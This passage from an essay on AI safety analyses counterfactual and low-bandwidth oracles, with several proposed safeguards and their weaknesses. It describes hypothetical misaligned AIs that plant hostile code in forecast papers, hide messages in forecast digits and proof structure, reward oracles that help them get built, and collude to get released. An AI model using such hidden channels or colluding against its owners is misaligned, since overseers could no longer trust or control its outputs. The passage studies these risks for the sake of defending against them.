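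Cohen and colleagues come closest to the case of the carried program when they discuss blackmail, where BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only by making the operator "its agent", knowingly or unknowingly, so an operator who does nothing outside defeats the threat. That defence works against blackmail, but applying it to the carried program would mean leaving the program unused on the disk. Cohen acknowledged the difficulty on the forum, where he wrote that nobody can rule out side effects of what happens in the room, "since these side effects are the only reason it's useful".

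Cohen and his coauthors don't regard a deceptive answer as dangerous, because the operators can discover the fault and try again. This is reasonable when a cancer researcher can test a proposal in a laboratory. It is much less reassuring when the answer is a program that fails in its third year of use, or a design for a safe AI without BoMAI's restrictions. Cohen said he would naturally ask for such a design, then spend the next episode asking why it would fail. If both answers were convincing and wrong, people might only discover the fault after building the AI.

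## Forecasting text that an AI may have written

The sealed room lets a person judge research plans. A counterfactual oracle doesn't need that judge if its owners ask it what researchers will have written by a certain date, because the grading machine only has to compare the forecast with the text that people actually publish.

*Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that would get useful work out of an oracle without adding risk. Dai's main entry asked a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, over some future period. After an erasure, the machine collects that period's top-voted posts and scores the oracle on how closely its text resembles them. Dai suggested measuring the resemblance with a machine-learning model, or with something simpler if the oracle might be able to attack that model. Another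 of his entries, "Plagiarize the future", did the same for any newspaper, journal or blog. He warned that the oracle would miss the worst disasters. If a disaster destroys the oracle or its grader, no score follows, so the oracle has no incentive to forecast it.

In 2020, Armstrong gave Dai the $350 prize for the best question to a counterfactual oracle. He found Dai's questions the most useful of those meant to speed up difficult human work. With these questions, the owners also don't have to define good research, because the forum's readers judge it by voting. Dai expected the posts to be safe because they would resemble what the researchers would have written themselves.

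In the discussion under *Contest*, a forum user called cousin_it proposed a more flexible question. The owners promise that if erasure occurs, they will watch the world for a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message, which could contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters. But cousin_it also saw that a misaligned AI might be in control by the time somebody writes the message, a danger that applies equally to Dai's questions.

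### How a hostile text reaches the present

Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example asks in 2027 for the text of its most important paper of 2032. A hostile text could reach it as follows:

1. The oracle forecasts a world in which erasure occurs, so nobody in 2027 reads its answer.
2. In some versions of that world, a misaligned AI takes control of the laboratory before 2032 and writes the paper. It includes code that it would like people in 2027 to run, and describes the code as a safety tool.
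3. An honest forecast therefore reproduces this AI's paper, including the code.
4. In the actual world, erasure doesn't occur. The laboratory reads the paper in 2027 and runs the code, five years early.

Without the forecast, the laboratory might have been lucky enough never to build such an AI. In that case, the forecast exposes it to a danger it would otherwise have escaped.

A weak oracle couldn't write a working copy of a much stronger AI, but it may still give dangerous answers by imitating one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a long analysis of how to use language models as predictors, compares the oracle to a human researcher doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human. According to the paper, the predictor needn't have seen any text by such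 an AI, as long as it understands that one could exist.

### Writing for a world the AI isn't in

The motive of the AI in 2032 is puzzling because its message can't change its own past. In its world, erasure occurred and nobody read the forecast. The message only has an effect in a different world, where the laboratory did read it.

Dai pointed out that the AI must therefore be willing to give something up in its own world to gain influence in another. He compared this to *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment in which someone who predicts people's choices very reliably tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. You see that it has landed tails. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss, the expected gain was $4,950 for someone disposed to pay and nothing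 for someone disposed to refuse. Decision theorists disagree about whether you should pay.

Erasure puts the AI in the position of the person whose coin lands tails in the thought experiment. If the AI is the kind of agent that would refuse to pay there, it won't write a message for 2027, and the oracle will forecast a paper without one. If it is the kind that would pay, it will write the message, and its odds are much better than in the thought experiment. With an erasure rate of one in a hundred, readers see the forecast in 99 cases for every one in which the AI has to write the message.

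Counting on the AI to refuse would be unwise. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a forum post written under Hubinger's mentorship, lists two other motives. The AI may suspect that it is inside a simulation whose operators will read its output, or it may cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does. The post describes a hypothetical AI with whole galaxies at its disposal that spends a thousand years staging fake research because this would use very little of its resources, and faking a single paper would use far less.

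Dai's condition also applies only to messages meant for the past. An AI that hasn't finished taking over by 2032 has ordinary reasons to deceive the people around it, and might publish a paper with a hidden flaw, intending them to act on it. An accurate forecast made in 2027 would reproduce that paper, including the flaw, even if the AI has never heard of the oracle.

The AI could also offer the oracle a perfect score for any prediction that contains instructions for building the AI sooner. Once the AI controls the source of the scores, it can keep this offer by recording such a prediction as true. An oracle that foresees this expects a perfect score for including the instructions, which it could hide in the last digits of a share price. This again requires an AI that will act for the sake of another world. The owners can make the offer harder to keep by installing a system that shuts the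 oracle down without reward if a takeover looks imminent, because the AI would then have to defeat that system before the episode ended.

### One hostile author in a hundred

Suppose a share *q* of the futures that the oracle considers possible have a hostile author. If the oracle picks one of these futures at random, in proportion to its probability, and outputs the text from it, the answer is hostile with probability *q*. With *n* independent samples, the chance of at least one hostile text is

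1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each sample independently has a 1% chance (*q*) of being hostile, the chance of drawing at least one hostile sample is about 10% for ten samples and 63% for a hundred. Hubinger and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a user can draw roughly 1/*q* samples before expecting a hostile one.

This assumes that the predictor itself is uncertain. It may instead have enough information to determine whether hostile AIs will write the papers of 2032, even though its users don't. In that case, a hundred samples would be either all hostile or all human, so if the users put the chance of hostile authorship at 1%, the risk for the whole batch is also 1%. The users can't easily tell whether the predictor is uncertain or only they are.

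Dai's oracle gives the text with the highest expected score instead of a random sample, which can be much worse. Suppose the score rewards only an exact match, and that in the 99% of futures with human authors, people are equally likely to write any of a million messages. Each human message then has a probability of about one in a million. If a hostile AI would always write the same text, that text has a probability of 1%, about ten thousand times that of any human message, so the oracle would give it every time. Partial credit for similar text reduces this problem, because human messages resemble one another, but a future AI would still benefit from being easy to predict.

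Worries like these led cousin_it to conclude that nobody should use oracles that output long texts. Dai thought this was too absolute, because using one might still be the best option in some circumstances. Dai seems right, but it depends on how far the owners can lower *q*.

### Shorter horizons and a private forum

The simplest remedy is to ask about a nearer date. If a hostile AI has a 2% chance of taking over in any given year, it has about a 10% chance of doing so within five years, but only about a 0.04% chance within a week. A hundred independent samples, each looking one week ahead, carry a total risk of about 4%.

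A one-week forecast is also less useful to the owners, since it saves them at most a week of work. They might compensate by asking for something extraordinary, such as a complete solution to AI alignment within the week. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this could make matters worse, because people are so unlikely to produce one in that time that a hidden AI becomes the more likely author. Feeding each week's forecast into the next question has the same problem, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight looks even less like human work than research that took a year.

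If the owners can split the research into independent parts, they can avoid this by running many short forecasts in parallel. But taking many samples creates a separate risk.

Chris Leong, a commenter on the contest, asked Dai what would happen if another AI had written some of the posts to manipulate their readers. Dai answered that if this was a realistic concern, the oracle could instead predict a more secure forum, such as one internal to an AI safety team. This would help against an AI that can post on public websites but can't get into the team's computers, though not against one that has taken over the team or persuades a member to post what it wants. The oracle's owners would also lose the work of everyone outside the team.

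### Asking about a world without advanced AI

Developers train language models to predict how documents continue, so a user can partly choose which world the model forecasts by supplying the start of a document. The model then predicts the rest as if that start had appeared on the internet. Hubinger and colleagues call this *conditioning*.

In 2020 some forum users discussed putting Dai's winning question to a future language model by giving it the opening line of a series of posts on how to inspect AI systems. One of them tried this on an existing model and got a bland introduction that soon digressed into definitions of artificial intelligence. Others listed dangers of using a more capable model. A post warning about super-persuasive arguments might include one as an example, and a post about how an AI could take over might contain a plan that terrorists could use. These dangers can arise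 even when the predicted author is a well-meaning human. Another participant worried about a slower problem, in which researchers choose their projects based on posts that are plausible continuations but don't contain especially good ideas.

Hubinger and colleagues gave a language model the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a short article that ended by crediting "an AI writer". They took this as a sign that the model was predicting an AI as the most likely author. This is weak evidence because, as they note, the developers' later training may have made the model more likely to describe itself as an AI. Their argument from chess is more convincing. An exceptionally strong game was most likely played by two exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. Similarly, as AI systems improve, asking a model for better work in effect becomes asking it to predict what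 an AI would produce.

They also point out that forecasting may be safe only when the world was going to be safe anyway. The forecast paper is probably fine if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in 2032, but probably not if they are likely to. To make their own world safer, users have to forecast one with better prospects.

One way to make it less likely that an AI wrote the predicted text is to condition on an event that would hold back AI development. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster that destroys chip factories, a severe solar flare, or even a nuclear war after which enough safety researchers survive to continue their work. But the user can only show the model evidence of such an event, such as news reports, and a sufficiently capable AI could have faked that evidence.

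*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* calculates the size of this risk. Suppose the model assigns a 0.1% probability to a hidden, manipulative AI already existing, and the user supplies reports of a war that the model would otherwise have considered 1% likely. The post pessimistically assumes that a hidden AI would know which reports users were going to supply and would make sure they appeared. The reports then multiply the odds of a hidden AI by 100, raising its probability from 0.1% to about 9%. If the war had been 0.1% likely, the probability of a hidden AI would rise to about 50%.

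So a condition can lower one risk while raising another. If the war cuts the chance of someone building a hostile AI later from 30% to 3%, the total risk is about 12%, which is still a large improvement. A less likely war could easily make the total worse.

Comparing their approach with the counterfactual oracle, Hubinger and colleagues note that the oracle's forecasts are also conditional, in this case on an erasure. A hidden AI might have caused that erasure by tampering with the random device. In the original derivation, the erasure rate made no difference to a perfect oracle, but that assumed nobody could influence the device. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that an AI exists and can force an erasure, and genuine erasures are equally rare, an oracle forecasting a world with an erasure should think it about as likely as not that the AI exists. Keeping the erasure rate fairly high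 reduces this risk.

Their other suggestions also have costs:

- *Forecast only the past.* Developers train the model on data from before a certain date and ask only about the time between then and now. This lowers the chance of a hidden AI to whatever it was on that date, but wastes all the newer data.
- *Condition on safer AI.* The user describes a world in which laboratories build AI by a method that works. But the user needs a good idea of what that method is, and anyone who had one could use it directly.
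- *Remove AI-written text from the training data.* The model might then learn never to predict an AI's writing. But the filter has to catch all of it, and a superintelligent AI could get humans to write its text for it.
- *Ask for less.* The user requests only work that humans could plausibly have done, and stops raising the request once the answers stop improving.

Asking for less seems the most dependable of these, since it avoids raising the probability the model assigns to an AI author. It also gives up most of the idea's appeal. Hubinger and colleagues accept that conditioning can't safely extract work that no conceivable human society could do.

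Whether the remaining risk is worth taking depends on the alternative. The *Strategy* post compares forecasting a plan's results with carrying out the plan. Let *c* be the chance that the plan would succeed in reality, and *n* the model's probability, before any conditions, that the world it forecasts has no manipulative AI. If the user conditions on the plan having succeeded, the chance of a genuine answer is

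nc / (nc + 1 − n)

With *c* = 10% and *n* = 99%, this is about 91%, so forecasting looks far better than attempting the plan. With *n* = 50%, it is about 9%, slightly worse than attempting the plan. The formula favors forecasting because it counts every genuine answer as a success. A real team of experts could approve a solution that doesn't work, and an accurate forecast would reproduce their mistake.

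### Counting messages instead of reading them

One contest entrant accepted that some of the forecast messages would be hostile and looked for a way to use them without reading any. The proposal borrows from *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics about a database, such as medical records, without revealing much about any one person in it. The publisher adds random noise to each statistic, so that changing one record barely changes the probability of any published result.

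In this proposal, each record is a message sampled from the oracle's forecast. Suppose ten of a hundred messages come from hostile AIs that cooperate. A program computes a simple statistic over the whole batch, such as how many messages sound panicked, and adds noise before anyone sees the result. If changing one message alters the probability of each published result by at most 1%, then changing ten alters it by at most about 10%, so the hostile AIs have almost no control over what the reader sees, whatever they write.

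That setting gives real protection but makes the count useless, because hiding each message so well requires noise that averages about 100, and there are only a hundred messages. A looser limit works better. The entrant suggested that if the hostile authors could at most double the probability of any result, they would have one bit of influence, about as much as a single yes-or-no answer. The average error in the reported share of panicked messages is then about 1.4 times the hostile share. If 10% of the messages are hostile, the error is about 14 percentage points, and if 1% are, it is about 1.4. Sampling more messages doesn't reduce this error, because the number of hostile ones grows in proportion.

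Dai objected that the method rules out many of the most useful questions, including all of his own. That much noise would make a research paper, or any other text that somebody needs to read, unusable. The entrant replied that the method might still work for stock prices, because a trader could look for a strategy that makes money even if some of the forecasts are fake. But traders who assumed fewer fakes could use less noise and get better forecasts, so those who took the danger least seriously would have an advantage in the market.

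### More text by AI systems

When Armstrong ran his contest, people wrote nearly everything on the internet. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages now contain text that an AI generated or edited, and that the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The estimates come from running two automatic detectors on 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and August 2026, and correcting for the detectors' errors.

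Some research writing, which Dai's oracle would have to predict, is now LLM-assisted too. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) collects estimates of how much, including up to 22% of computer science preprints and up to 9% of papers in the Nature group's journals by September 2024. These figures are two years old, and current ones are probably higher.

None of this evidence measures *q* directly. Most of the text comes from people who wanted help with a web page or a paper, and a paper polished by an AI isn't hostile. But the evidence weakens Dai's original assurance that the oracle would show researchers only the sort of thing they would have written themselves. An accurate forecast of next year's posts will include some that an AI drafted, and the safety of those posts depends on that AI. The same is true of a private forum if the team's own members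 use AI assistants to write.

It also makes filtering harder. If 24% of pages contain AI text and a filter catches 95% of those without removing any human ones, about 1.6% of the remaining pages still contain it. But one detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only about 15% of the AI-written text in languages other than English. Training only on data from before 2022 avoids the problem, since their estimates for that period are close to zero, but the predictor then misses more recent data with each year that passes.

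When a model predicts text by an AI author, its general picture of AI systems may affect what it writes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about aligned AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The effects were weaker after the later stages of training but didn't disappear.

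This suggests that developers could make the AI authors in a predictor's forecasts more benign by choosing its training text. But the experiment measured how the models behaved, not how they forecast future documents. The approach also conflicts with the goal of accurate forecasting. If a hostile AI is likely to write the laboratory's paper in 2032, predicting a friendly author is a mistake, and a more capable predictor might infer from the rest of its data that the author is likely to be hostile.

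## Restricting the form of the answer

A misaligned AI can hide code in a forecast paper only because a paper is long enough to contain it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, has to pick its answer from a short list fixed in advance, so it can't pass on a text that its owners haven't already approved.

### Picking from a list

Choosing one answer from a list *L* of |*L*| answers conveys log₂|*L*| bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. Naming one of 1,000 companies takes about 10 bits, while a very small program, one kilobyte long, takes 8,000.

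Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest two ways to draw up the list. The owners can include only answers they know or strongly suspect to be safe. To allow more general answers, they can estimate *K*, the size of the smallest harmful message, and allow every message shorter than that. Estimating *K* looks hard, because the harm depends on what readers do with a message as well as on its length. For example, one bit is enough to do harm if the question is whether to open a dam's floodgates. An entrant in *Contest* proposed asking an oracle how few bits it would need to do humanity significant harm if it were malevolent, but nobody could score the answer without letting an oracle try to do that harm.

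The list forms only part of the question, and the reward supplies the rest. Suppose the owners want to know which company's stock will do best over the next week. They read the oracle's choice, *o*, act on it, and pay this reward when the week ends:

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here *r*(*o*) is the chosen company's rank, with 1 for the best performer. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. On a list of 1,000 companies, a choice that finishes eleventh earns 989/999, or about 0.99.

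Unlike a counterfactual oracle, this one earns its reward on answers that people read, so it can gain by naming a stock that will rise because it was named. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*. They add a blank answer, ∅, to the list and require that

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

where both sides range over the answers *o*′ on the list. In words, the answer that would be best if the oracle kept silent must still be best when it speaks.

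Suppose three stocks would change by +5%, +4% and −1% if the oracle named none of them. If being named adds half a percentage point, the first stock wins whichever one the oracle names, and the condition holds. If being named adds three points, the second stock also wins when the oracle names it, so two answers earn the full reward. If it adds ten points, any of the three wins when named, so all three answers earn the full reward and the oracle is choosing the winner instead of predicting it. In one sample entry in *Contest*, the programmer invests discreetly in the chosen company, which would help keep the effect small.

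### Scoring a recommendation against a random one

Some choices have no official result to check against. If a foundation funds the research project that an oracle recommends, it will see how that project turned out, but not whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose also funding a project picked at random from the list of candidates, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its own choice did. The people who judge the projects can be entirely subjective, because a capable oracle can predict their judgments.

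Subjective scoring gives the oracle a reason to influence its judges, but a short list of possible answers limits its ability to do so. Another sample entry asks which of the writer's friends will surprise him most in the next two weeks. He conceded that the oracle might influence his idea of what "surprise" means, but the list of friends was so short that the oracle's answer could carry only about three bits of information.

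A larger weakness is that the people running the projects know which one the oracle picked. They may work harder on it, or the judges may favour it. To avoid this, one contest entry has the oracle rank a million possible experiments by how much practical knowledge each would yield. A program picks three at random and gives them to the researchers without revealing how the oracle ranked them. The researchers carry them out, and a panel of experts ranks the results. The oracle scores only if its order agrees with the panel's. Afterwards, the program releases the oracle's top ten in random order.

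Erasure can also keep the judges from learning the oracle's choice. *Contest* describes a counterfactual version in which the owners ask the oracle which team it expects to beat the others most consistently. They promise that if they don't see the answer, they will fund two random teams for a year and compare them. This removes the incentive to influence anyone, but scores become very rare. With 50 teams and an erasure rate of one in a hundred, the owners would fund the team the oracle chose in a scored episode about once in 2,500 questions.

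### Harmful choices from a harmless list

A short list also limits how far an oracle can steer events. If a disaster follows a randomly chosen answer from the list *L* with probability *p*, it follows the most dangerous answer with probability at most |*L*| × *p*, a limit reached when that answer accounts for all of the risk. For example, if a random choice among eight answers carries a risk of one in a million, the worst choice carries at most eight in a million.

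The bound is reassuring only when *p* is small. In a contest entry called "Consequentialist", the oracle would choose the best action from a list written by humans. The owners would carry it out, and judges would later score the consequences. The forum user cousin_it, who had warned about messages from a future AI, pointed out that this design has a milder version of the same problem. If a misaligned AI is about to emerge and one of the listed actions would stop it, the oracle will recommend a different action, because the AI can give the oracle a perfect score after taking over.

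Suppose there are eight actions, and the judges would give 0.9 to the one that stops the AI. The other seven each lead to a takeover before the judges report, after which the AI records a score of 1. The oracle then picks one of those seven. A random choice would already have led to disaster seven times in eight, so the bound offers no protection. If the owners were leaning towards the right action, following the oracle's advice could lead to a takeover they would probably have avoided. This could happen even though the answer carried only three bits and each action on the list looked reasonable to the owners when they wrote it.

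The example depends on an AI that returns a favour even when it gains nothing by doing so. Some agents might do this, and a takeover could also leave the score at its maximum for other reasons. Ending the episode before a takeover is possible removes the incentive. But then the judges have to score a course of action before seeing most of its consequences, so the oracle does best by choosing actions that look good early.

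### How much a number can hide

Many questions call for a number, and a number can contain more information than its reader needs. *Slack* is the part of an answer that an oracle can change while lowering its score little or not at all, and so can use to carry other content.

Suppose an oracle gives the probability of an event to ten decimal places, and its score is minus the squared error. Reporting *o* instead of its true expectation *m* lowers its expected score by (*o* − *m*)². Changing the last six decimals moves the forecast by less than 0.0001, so it lowers the expected score by less than 10⁻⁸. Six decimal digits can take a million values, so the oracle can use them to send about 20 bits of arbitrary information (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20).

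A million such forecasts can hold 20 million bits, or about 2.5 megabytes, which is enough for a substantial program or roughly four long novels. Hiding that much data adds at most 0.01 to the forecaster's total penalty, the same as giving a 10% chance to one event that doesn't happen. No grader would notice this in the scores. A forecast of 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does, so luck on a single question can change the score by forty million times as much as the hidden digits in one forecast.

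A perfect score-maximiser wouldn't use this space, because it wouldn't give up even 10⁻⁸ in score. The danger comes from trained systems, which maximise their scores only roughly. Training barely penalises errors in the tenth decimal, so a system that had picked up some other aim could pursue it there with almost no loss of score. Someone also has to extract the digits and assemble them, since a megabyte scattered over a million forecasts does nothing by itself. One commenter on *Contest* imagined an accomplice who looks for the hidden message because he expects a reward. Another AI system with access to the forecasts could do this too.

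The scoring method can also create slack. In the ranking of a million experiments, the oracle's score depends on only three of them, drawn at random. The chance that the draw includes any of a given ten experiments is about 3 in 100,000, so the oracle could put ten of its own choosing at the top and expect to lose almost nothing in score. Those ten are the ones the researchers will want to run next. A choice of ten from a million carries about 178 bits. Releasing the names in random order is a good precaution, because their order could have carried another 22 bits.

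### Rounding

The simplest remedy is for the owners' machine to round every forecast before anyone sees it. Rounding to four decimals destroys all 20 bits of the hidden message. It moves the forecast by at most 0.00005 and lowers the expected score by at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is less than the message might have lowered it.

The oracle can still send a message through the remaining digits, but at a greater loss. Each further digit it uses carries another 3.3 bits and multiplies the greatest possible loss by about a hundred. If the machine rounds to two decimals, the oracle can still send one bit per forecast by making the last digit odd or even. This shifts the forecast by at most 0.01 and loses at most 0.0001. A million forecasts would then carry 125 kilobytes, a twentieth of the original message, at up to ten thousand times the loss. This channel poses little risk to an owner who asks only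 a few hundred questions.

Rounding to two decimals adds at most 0.000025 to the squared error, but this measure understates the harm for rare events. If a dam has a 0.4% chance of failing this year, the engineers will read a zero and may cancel an inspection. The owners can use uneven steps instead, allowing only 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30%, 50% and the matching values above 50%. This gives 13 possible answers, or under 4 bits, and the dam's risk is reported as 0.3%. In the worst case, such as a true probability of 40%, the machine has to move its answer by ten points, which adds 0.01 to the squared error.

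Rounding does nothing to prevent swaying. The self-fulfilling profit forecast of 10.5 has only one decimal, and no sensible amount of rounding would stop it from coming true. Owners worried about both problems can round the answers and use erasure.

### Proofs as answers

A formal proof is an attractive kind of answer because a machine can check it immediately. A *proof checker* is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. If it accepts the proof, the theorem holds, even if the author is untrustworthy.

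One contest entrant wanted an oracle to solve mathematical problems so that the prize money could fund AI safety research. He assumed at first that a correct proof in a formal language would contain no hidden messages. Another participant replied that this was never safe to assume, because he could easily hide a message in a correct proof himself by adding unnecessary steps and lemmas (small results proved along the way).

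A prover can use this slack without losing any reward. A forecast under a proper scoring rule has one best value, but every proof that the checker accepts earns the same reward, so even a perfect maximiser has no reason to prefer a plain proof to one that contains a message. If a proof uses 1,000 lemmas that don't depend on one another, the prover can arrange them in 1,000! orders, so the choice of order alone can carry about 8,500 bits, a little over a kilobyte.

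Real proofs can be much longer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an OpenAI model's resolution of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The written proof took 18 pages. The version in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised. If one line in ten allowed a choice between two equivalent wordings, the file would have room for 15 kilobytes of hidden content.

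Participants in the thread proposed several ways to remove the slack. Gurkenglas, a forum user, suggested accepting only the shortest proof. The oracle would also have to prove to the checker that no shorter one exists, and humans would never see that second proof. This would prevent padding, but nobody knows how to prove that a proof of any interesting length is the shortest. Trying every shorter text is hopeless, since there are more texts of 300 bits than atoms in the observable universe. Someone suggested running several oracles and taking the shortest proof any of them finds. That makes padding risky for each oracle, but doesn't show that the chosen proof has no padding.

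Several proofs may also tie for shortest. Another commenter proposed putting all proofs in a fixed order and always using the first. Combined with Gurkenglas's rule, this would leave exactly one acceptable proof of each theorem, so the oracle would have no choice about what the proof contained. Confirming that a proof comes first is just as hard as confirming that it is shortest. The commenter doubted that any ordering would rule out every way of encoding a message, and hoped only to make the encoding so convoluted that no human could extract the message.

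An easier approach is to rewrite the proof automatically in a standard form. A program can delete comments and unused lemmas, rename the variables in sequence and sort whatever can be sorted. In the example with 1,000 lemmas, sorting them removes all 8,500 bits. The program can't easily remove the choice between two different arguments for the same lemma, so a long proof would still have some room for hidden information.

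The original entrant developed his idea into a set of precautions in which several oracles with different random starting points would work on the same problem without information about the outside world. A program would delete everything unless their outputs were identical. He hoped that honest oracles would agree while dishonest ones would lie in different ways. One objection was that dishonest oracles might also agree, because there could be a single most profitable lie. It seems at least as serious a problem that honest oracles might not agree. Two of them will rarely write a long proof in exactly the same words, so the program would delete nearly everything unless the owners first imposed a standard form.

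He also wanted another AI to search the proofs for hidden messages. It would have to be trained on proofs in which human researchers had hidden messages, so it would learn to catch only the kinds of messages humans hide. He wasn't sure of the scheme either, and worried that a proof might corrupt the other systems that processed it.

His scheme also included an oracle that would only check proofs and report 1 or 0. Another participant pointed out that this checker needn't be an AI, because ordinary software can apply the rules of logic. He still meant to publish the proofs, but owners who worry about hidden messages could release only the verdict and delete the text. Similarly, an earlier entry had the oracle guess the lost passwords of bitcoin wallets and a program enter each guess, so that no human read it.

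A verdict carries one bit. The owners can trust a 1 because the oracle can't fake it, but a 0 means only that no proof arrived. The oracle can cause a 0 by withholding a proof it could have written, though it then loses the reward. The owners also don't learn why the theorem is true, which is often why a mathematician wants a proof. The verdict is more useful to someone who only needs to know that something is true, such as that a piece of software meets its specification.

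### What the checker covered in OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the three came from a cluster without proofs in Lean, whose checker is designed to catch such mistakes.

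Most of the results had no such protection. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main ones came with a Lean proof and that OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

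Even where a Lean proof exists, the checker establishes only that the formal statement follows from its stated assumptions. A person still has to confirm that this statement means what the manuscript claims, and the checker doesn't check the manuscript's own proof. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the written proof with the Lean code and finds that they don't match. For example, the Lean code often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding written results do. The Lean code therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

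The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the code does reflect a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. *Unit* (2026), which presents a new proof checker, tries to make such mismatches easier to find by letting readers compare the lemmas and definitions in a formal proof with those in a detailed written one. The paper describes this comparison as local evidence and acknowledges that agreement can't establish that the two arguments correspond.

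The faults found so far look like ordinary mathematical mistakes and careless translation, not hidden messages. But the case shows that a checker may constrain only a small part of a published answer. Someone who trusts a manuscript because Lean accepted the accompanying code is trusting prose that no machine has checked, and the prose gives its author far more freedom than the code does. A cautious owner would publish the formal statement and the checker's verdict, and withhold the prose until people had some other reason to trust its author.

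Who chooses the theorem also matters. If the owners choose it, the oracle has no control over the statement it proves. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, because the questions were so specific or ran against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. A system that chooses its own theorems can send a message through the choice, even if the owners publish only statements and verdicts.

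The bit counts in the table below include everything the oracle could vary in one answer, even if varying it would lower the score.

| Form of answer | Bits allowed | Use retained | Route left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | Deciding between two options | Making the answer come true by giving it |
| One of 1,000 companies | About 10 | Choosing an investment or a project | The same, and picking a harmful option |
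| Ten of a million experiments, in random order | About 178 | A shortlist for further work | Filling the shortlist at almost no cost in score |
| Probability to ten decimals | About 33 | Full accuracy | Swaying readers, and about 20 nearly free bits |
| Probability to two decimals | About 7 | Most accuracy, except for rare events | Swaying readers, and about one cheap bit |
| Probability from 13 fixed values | Under 4 | Rough odds, including for rare events | Swaying readers |
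| Checker's verdict on a given theorem | 1 | Knowing that the theorem holds | Withholding a proof |
| First in order of the shortest proofs | 0, if anyone could confirm it | A proof that people can read | None through the wording |
| Formal proof as the oracle wrote it | Thousands or more | Study and reuse of the argument | Hidden content in order, names and extra steps |
| Paper in ordinary language | No fixed limit | Explanation and new ideas | Swaying readers, reproducing a hostile author's text, and hidden content |

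## Using several predictors at once

Limiting the length of each answer doesn't limit what several answers contain when combined. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that even two short answers can be dangerous together.

Suppose the owners are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle picks from 32 messages that the owners have approved, but the combined answer can be any of 1,024 pairs, which nobody has checked. If one pair would persuade people to release both oracles, each oracle gains by supplying its half.

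This only works if neither oracle's score has been settled when people read the combined answer. A chemist could ask an oracle which of 32 catalysts to use, test the catalyst, give the oracle its reward and shut it down before asking another for the best of 32 temperatures. The catalyst oracle then gains nothing from the combined answer. This wouldn't work for a password, because nobody can test half of one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that break into parts people can check one at a time. Forecasts rarely break up this way. For example, by the time the owners can confirm which half of the market contained the week's best stock, they already know which stock it was.

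Armstrong later argued that oracles answering in turn can collude without any prior agreement. Once one oracle has given half of a harmful message, the next earns the most by completing it, and the first oracle can foresee this. He thought that oracles answering simultaneously and in isolation would be safe if each considered only the effects of its own answer. That seems slightly too strong. Suppose an honest half earns 0.9, two harmful halves earn 1 each, and a harmful half without its partner earns nothing. An oracle that is more than 90% sure the other will give its harmful half does best by giving its own. Isolation makes such confidence unlikely but not impossible.

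### A chain reaching back from a future AI

Erasure doesn't solve the problem if several oracles have separate random draws. As described earlier, a future misaligned AI could reward a counterfactual oracle for a message that gets the AI built sooner. A single oracle can hasten the AI's arrival only within its *prediction horizon*, the time between its answer and the outcome used to score it. The forum user cousin_it noticed that a series of oracles could pass the message much further back in time, and Armstrong worked out this *bucket chain* in detail.

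Suppose the owners ask a new oracle every morning to forecast the market two mornings ahead. If every oracle answered honestly, a misaligned AI would appear at noon on day 10. Suppose also that people who read the AI's design could have it running by the same evening. The chain works backwards:

- *Day 9.* This oracle gets its score on day 11. In its erasure world, nobody reads its answer, the AI appears on day 10, and the AI can make the market match the forecast. It does so only if the forecast contains its design, so the oracle includes the design. If erasure doesn't occur, people read the answer and the AI is running by the evening of day 9.
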